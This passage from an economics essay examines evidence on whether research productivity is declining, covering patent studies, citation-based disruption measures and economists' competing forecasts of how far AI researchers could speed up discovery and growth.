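Patents per research dollar rose to about one and a half times their initial level. Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, the 5% whose text differs most from earlier patents while resembling later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then dropped steeply, but finished above their starting level. That series ends in 2011, so it can't show whether the recovery continued.

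Earlier economists had found that patents per research dollar were falling, and Fort and colleagues find that companies listed on the stock market produced fewer per dollar at the end of the period than at the start. But those companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. These declining shares are a problem for the Bloom paper's firm-level evidence, which comes from listed companies and manufacturers.

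Fort and colleagues then compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in a firm's accumulated research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents, and by 2012–2016 with about 5% more. After accounting for the average firm's research, they found a clear decline in its patenting in only two of 18 tests. One of those two is the most direct test, which compares ordinary patent counts with research spending, and they acknowledge that it gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find.

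The link between patents and growth also persisted. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew about 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth in sales per worker that was not explained by patents, firm size or firm age rose until about 1990 and then fell almost to its level in the late 1970s. Part of the peak is an artefact, because the census of finance firms began only in 1992, though the decline continued long afterwards.

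Fort and colleagues suggest several explanations. Firms may learn less from one another's ideas than they used to, or the largest firms may have become better at keeping rivals out. Many American firms also now design products at home and make them abroad, so their American sales may understate what their research earns. The estimates are correlations, so they can't show which explanation is right.

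Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion about research in American manufacturing. They find that its effect on firms' productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that research also became obsolete faster and rivalry over technology intensified. Each firm could then gain more from its own research while the whole economy gained less, because some of that firm's gain would come at its rivals' expense.

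### Are patents a good count of ideas?

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Bloom and his co-authors measure percentage growth per researcher, whereas Fort and colleagues count patents per dollar. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher produces more new ideas as knowledge accumulates, but not enough to keep percentage growth per researcher from falling. Rising patents per dollar are compatible with that, but harder to reconcile with the Bloom team's estimate for the whole economy, a β of about 3, which implies that each researcher also produces fewer new ideas.

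Research productivity as Bloom defines it would be constant only if the growth rate of the total patent stock had risen as fast as research effort. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate did rise, with large swings, but they don't test whether it kept pace with research effort. They also acknowledge that a larger flow of patents does not guarantee a higher growth rate.

Patents may not be a stable measure either. Firms keep many inventions secret, and the patent office's standards change. If firms began to split each invention into several patents, patents per dollar would rise without any rise in invention. Fort and colleagues partly address these problems. Their statistical method allows for changes that affect every firm equally, and when they use citations to judge quality, they exclude firms' citations of their own patents. If patents had become mostly trivial, their link with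 growth should also have weakened. But the statistical method could miss a change that raised patenting mainly in research-heavy firms. Fort and colleagues also raise the possibility that the ideas that matter most for growth are never patented, which their method cannot rule out.

Moore's law is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the whole problem lies in bringing ideas to market. Chip density is a physical measure of what engineers achieved, so obstacles to selling a good chip can't explain why each doubling needed more research. Fort and colleagues accept that research in a maturing field can yield less and less until a new field opens, and they say this fits the Bloom paper's case studies.

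### Do markets reward innovators less?

A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk goes further than Fort and colleagues, arguing that researchers are as inventive as ever and that growth has slowed because markets reward the most innovative firms less than they used to. On this view, progress studies should focus less on laboratories and grants and more on competition.

The argument rests on allocative efficiency, the extent to which more productive firms win market share from less productive ones. Suppose two firms, with productivities of 10 and 20, each have half the market. Their average productivity is 15. If the more productive firm takes three-quarters of the market, the average rises to 17.5, although neither firm has improved. The essay cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that American firms' own productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market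 share. This is the essay's best evidence, because it would explain slower growth without any shortage of ideas.

The essay also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who found that lagging firms had become less likely to catch up with the leaders in their industry. It concludes that better firms can't overtake less productive ones. But in this model, as one of the essay's footnotes explains, the lagging firms are the less productive ones, trying to match the leader. Akcigit and Ates think knowledge is spreading more slowly from leaders to laggards. If they are right, larger rewards for innovators could make this problem worse, because patents reward inventors by keeping rivals from using their ideas.

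The essay also cites evidence from the stock market. Economists can estimate what a patent is worth to a company from how the company's share price moves when the patent is granted. In an earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) found that extra research was associated with smaller and smaller increases in this value over time, but with at least as many patents as before. The essay concludes that firms were making better technology and gaining less from it.

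The fall in patent value per research dollar doesn't establish that ideas are running out. The ratio peaked during the internet boom of the late 1990s, so part of the later fall may reflect share prices returning to normal. The measure also covers only listed companies and estimates private profit rather than benefit to society. A trivial patent can get a high estimate if it blocks a competitor, and a major discovery can get a low one if the firm can't profit from it. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) add in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* that the estimates tend to be too low for the most valuable patents and too high for the least valuable. They also warn that such estimates can confuse an invention's worth with the strength of its legal protection or the firm's skill at selling it.

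A fall in value could therefore mean that markets reward innovators less, that patents protect them less, or that the inventions themselves have become less useful. The last explanation would support the view that good ideas are getting harder to find. The 2026 version of Fort and colleagues' paper no longer reports the measure. It also doesn't support the essay's claim that breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled, because it reports only that the ratio ended higher than it started.

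### Is new work less disruptive?

Other researchers use citations to look for a slowdown. The CD index scores a paper or patent from −1 to 1, depending on whether later work cites it alone or along with its references. Suppose ten later papers cite a new study, its references, or both. Six cite only the study, which suggests that it has replaced the earlier work, and each counts as +1. Two cite both the study and its references, and each counts as −1. The last two cite only the references and count as 0. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4, which makes the study moderately disruptive.

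Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from each one's first five years. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, they reported that the average score for papers fell by 92% to 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field, and the average for patents fell by 79% to 92% from 1980 to 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. As with the Bloom paper, the average fell because the total grew while the number of important results held steady.

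Vincent Holst and co-authors think the decline comes largely from faulty records. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite those references. Every paper that cites the original then counts as +1, so the original gets the maximum score of 1 however ordinary it is. Suppose such records make up 20% of papers in an early decade and 2% in a later one, while all other papers average 0.05 in both. The overall average would fall from 0.24 to about 0.07, even though science had not changed.

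*Nature* published the criticism on 12 August 2026 with a reply from Park's team, who said they still find a decline when they use the critics' own model. This is a good answer to the claim that missing references explain the whole decline, but it doesn't establish that the decline is as large as the 2023 paper reported. Longer reference lists could also lower scores, because they give later authors more chances to cite a paper together with something it cites. A 2026 inventory covers 105 studies, but it isn't independent because its authors include the original team.

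The CD index is independent of the Bloom paper's measure. It includes no figures for research spending or economic growth, and Bloom and his co-authors did not use citation patterns to measure research productivity. Even if Holst and his co-authors are entirely right, chipmakers still needed 18 times as much research to keep up with Moore's law. And if papers have become less disruptive, that would not show how much research it takes to raise crop yields or save a year of life.

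## What the finding implies for hopes that AI will speed up discovery

In the decades Bloom and his co-authors studied, research effort could grow only as fast as firms and governments could hire people. If AI systems could do the same work, effort could grow as fast as computing power. The growth equation in their paper shows how much difference that would make.

Suppose AI makes American research effort ten times as large overnight, and effort then carries on growing at its old rate. With TFP growth of 1.5% a year and β at 3.1, the published figure for the whole economy, the equation gives this path:

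| Years after the tenfold rise | TFP growth per year | TFP compared with no rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | the same |
| 5 | 5.2% | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 3.5% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 2.3% | 1.8 times |
| 50 | 1.6% | 2.0 times |
| Long run | 1.5% | 2.1 times |

Growth is ten times as fast at first, but each advance makes the next one harder, and most of the increase in the growth rate disappears within ten years. TFP ends up about 2.1 times as high as it would have been (10 raised to the power 1/3.1), a one-time gain equal to about fifty years of ordinary progress. To hold growth at 15% a year, research effort would have to keep growing by about 47% a year instead of 4.7%.

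The effect is much larger in a field with a low β. In chips, where β is about 0.2, the same tenfold rise would eventually make density 100,000 times what it would otherwise have been, if physics allowed it. People who expect AI mainly to improve computing can therefore be far more optimistic than people thinking about the whole economy, even if both accept the Bloom paper.

### Counting AI systems as researchers

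The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think research effort could grow fast enough to overwhelm diminishing returns. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they use the Bloom team's equation to estimate how much effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They allow for researchers duplicating one another's work by setting λ at 3/4, which lowers β to 2.4. Effort would first have to jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times as fast. It would then have to grow by 40% a year for a decade, a further 29-fold rise, for a total increase of about 600-fold.

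They think AI could supply far more than that. They estimate that AI systems were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, while the computing power available to run them grew 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing just as AI matches human researchers, and AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, which is still about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that TFP would end the decade about 50 times as high, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

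With numbers this large, the exact value of β matters much less than whether AI can replace human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time, such as drug trials, but they argue that AI could plan experiments extremely carefully, get more out of existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine.

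In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a world in which extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining work has to be done in sequence. The ten-million-fold rise in research effort would then lift growth from 1.5% to only about 20% a year, even before ideas get any harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade would no longer be clear in that case.

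AI could also speed up research on AI itself, since better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to the efficiency of their software, and they didn't duplicate one another's work, the Bloom team's equation implies that progress would accelerate only if β for AI software were below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of such acceleration is roughly even. They rely partly on estimates by Erdil and colleagues, who warned that the data often can't establish how progress depends on research effort.

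*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to Moore's law. It discusses how AI might advance from human-level ability to superintelligence, and treats the growing difficulty of research as one possible obstacle. It estimates that effective computing power, which includes gains from better software as well as from more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, an AI company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers in a little over a year, whereas the chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort by as much.

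The tenfold figure includes growing investment in hardware, so part of the increase would require more spending. If the budget stayed fixed and the computing cost of a given task fell fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, an 18-fold increase would still take only about two years. They think the problem may be only a minor friction, but they limit the argument to the thinking part of research. Chip engineers also needed factories, materials and test equipment, which a company can't copy as easily as software.

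### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose work supplied much of the theory behind the Bloom paper, expects AI to speed up growth gradually because of weak links, which are tasks that are hard to speed up and so limit the output of the whole process. Suppose a new drug takes two years of laboratory design and eight years of trials. If AI made the design work instant, the drug would still take eight years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices extremely fast while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

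The history of computing is good evidence for this view. Jones remarks in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but that its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. They treat the economy as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If machines performed a set of tasks without limit and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of

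(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income that goes to those tasks, and σ measures how easily other tasks can replace them. The gain depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that all work done by thinking makes up a third of the economy. Unlimited output from that third would raise total output by only about 18% at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. The gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5, and total output would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

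Jones and Tonetti disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse on this point. If fields of technology are poor substitutes for one another, progress depends much more on the slowest fields than on the average. For example, a thousand new theorems would not make up for a shortage of nurses or electricians.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Its equation for new ideas uses the Bloom paper's diminishing returns, equivalent to a β of 3. In their draft of March 2026, whose numbers they call preliminary, they consider two cases:

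- **AI continues past patterns of automation.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant.
- **Machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The model then produces infinite income around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

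Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, but the second case shows that weak links may delay very fast growth without preventing it. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between. The timing depends on how quickly machines take over the last tasks, which we can't determine from history. Even the history of automation they use is uncertain, because they measured it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement".

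Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the Bayesian Investor blogger finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects machines to take over tasks earlier than Jones does. The fastest scenario in the version of Jones's paper discussed in that post reaches 13% growth by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%.

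### From more ideas to more growth

Even a large supply of good ideas might not raise growth much if the obstacle lies elsewhere in the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, draws this conclusion from Fort and colleagues' study of patents and firms. It argues that if researchers have not become less productive, adding millions of AI researchers may not fix what is holding growth back.

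EIG suggests other possible causes besides the slower spread of ideas between firms. The labour force has grown more slowly since the 1970s, and economists have linked this to people starting companies at a lower rate. Large firms may also use political connections to protect themselves. One study found that market leaders were more likely to have such connections and less likely to innovate.

Fort and colleagues' results support only part of this argument. Firms with more patents still grew faster, which suggests that extra ideas from AI would help the firms that had them. The slowdown that Fort and colleagues could not explain affected firms in general, and their data do not show that AI would leave it unchanged. EIG itself accepts that AI could raise growth in other ways, such as by making some goods and services cheaper to provide.

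AI could also produce more papers without producing more progress, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They compared using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. If scientists lack the attention needed to check and absorb new work, extra papers add to the backlog of unchecked work.

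A large increase in the number of papers would make some of the Bloom team's figures for medicine look worse, because the team used publications to measure research effort in those cases. If AI doubled the number of cancer papers and the years of life saved stayed the same, measured research productivity for cancer would halve.

### What Bloom, Cowen and others expect

In a webinar in February 2026, Bloom cited the 2020 paper as an explanation for slower productivity growth and treated whether AI would reverse the trend as an open question. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary of the talk, *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, he described an enormous range of forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, projected economic growth of 10% to 20% a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected only a tiny gain over a decade. Bloom suggested that, with so little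 history to go on, managers' expectations might be the best data available.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bloom and twelve co-authors surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

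The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. The Americans among them expected 2.25%, or about three-quarters of a point a year. Yotzov and colleagues call this a sizeable improvement after a long period of weak productivity growth, and they cite the Bloom paper on that weak growth.

Executives know their own firms well, so the survey is a useful check on forecasts from people who build AI. But it can't answer Bloom's question about research productivity, because it covers sales per employee, not discoveries. It also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which may be the ones that use AI best. The executives answered before the AI advances of 2026.

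Cowen is hopeful about technology but expects AI to raise growth slowly. When the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 arrived in late 2020, he began to suggest that the great stagnation was ending. But in a 2025 blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he predicted that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. One reason is that the least efficient sectors, such as government and much of health care, tend to take up a growing share of the economy as other sectors improve. Another is that people and institutions become the bottleneck. For example, regulators would still have to approve new drugs even if AI found promising ones ten times as fast.

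An extra half a point of annual growth would make the economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be. But half a point is tiny beside the forecasts of MacAskill and Moorhouse, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas can't explain the gap. With β at 3.1, research effort would have to grow only about 1.6 percentage points a year faster to add half a point to long-run growth. Someone who expects AI research effort to multiply every year and still forecasts half a point must believe, as Cowen does, that other things will hold the economy back.

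AI is an obvious candidate for the better tools that Crawford hopes will help people find ideas. Collison co-founded the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that trains AI models on DNA sequences and cell data. Nielsen, by contrast, worries about the dangers of faster discovery. In a 2025 essay on the risks of superintelligence, he argued that a deep understanding of nature also makes it easier to build catastrophic weapons, even if the AI that supplies it does exactly what people ask.

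### What the evidence of 2026 shows

AI has made major discoveries in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including a proof that solutions to one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Another is a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed advantage of quantum computers. A single batch of AI runs also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean.

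Mathematics is also the field where weak links should matter least, because a mathematician needs no laboratory or clinical trial and a computer can check a finished proof. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expected AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

Research that depends on experiments is harder to speed up. Genewein and colleagues note that AI already helps researchers write code and plan and analyse experiments. But even an artificial researcher that thinks far faster than a person has to wait for the results, and the wait is longer when somebody has to make a physical product, such as a better chip. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how much AI will speed up such research.

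Economists would need to compare growth with the cost of the research behind it to show that AI has raised research productivity in Bloom's sense. Their answer would depend on how they counted AI. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on computing that does the work of 1,000 researchers, each of whom would cost $100,000 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count 1,000 extra researchers. Bloom and his co-authors would count only ten, because they divide spending by a wage. If the laboratory's discoveries led to as much growth as the work of 1,000 people, research productivity on the Bloom measure would be 100 times as high for that spending as for the same spending on human researchers. Successful AI research would therefore reverse the decline that Bloom's team measured.

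Faster improvement in chip density or crop yields, without a matching rise in research spending, would be better evidence than a theorem that the decline in research productivity had reversed. Research productivity is measured here as a growth rate divided by research effort, and a theorem, however important, has no growth rate and so can't show a reversal. Its effect on the economy may be zero or may take decades to appear.

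National productivity figures showed no clear change when Bloom spoke in February 2026. According to Balsinde, he put productivity growth at roughly 1% a year, down from a peak of around 4% in the 1960s. AI companies have spent heavily on their own research, which counts as research effort in Bloom's measure. Research productivity would rise only if growth increased by a larger percentage than total research effort.
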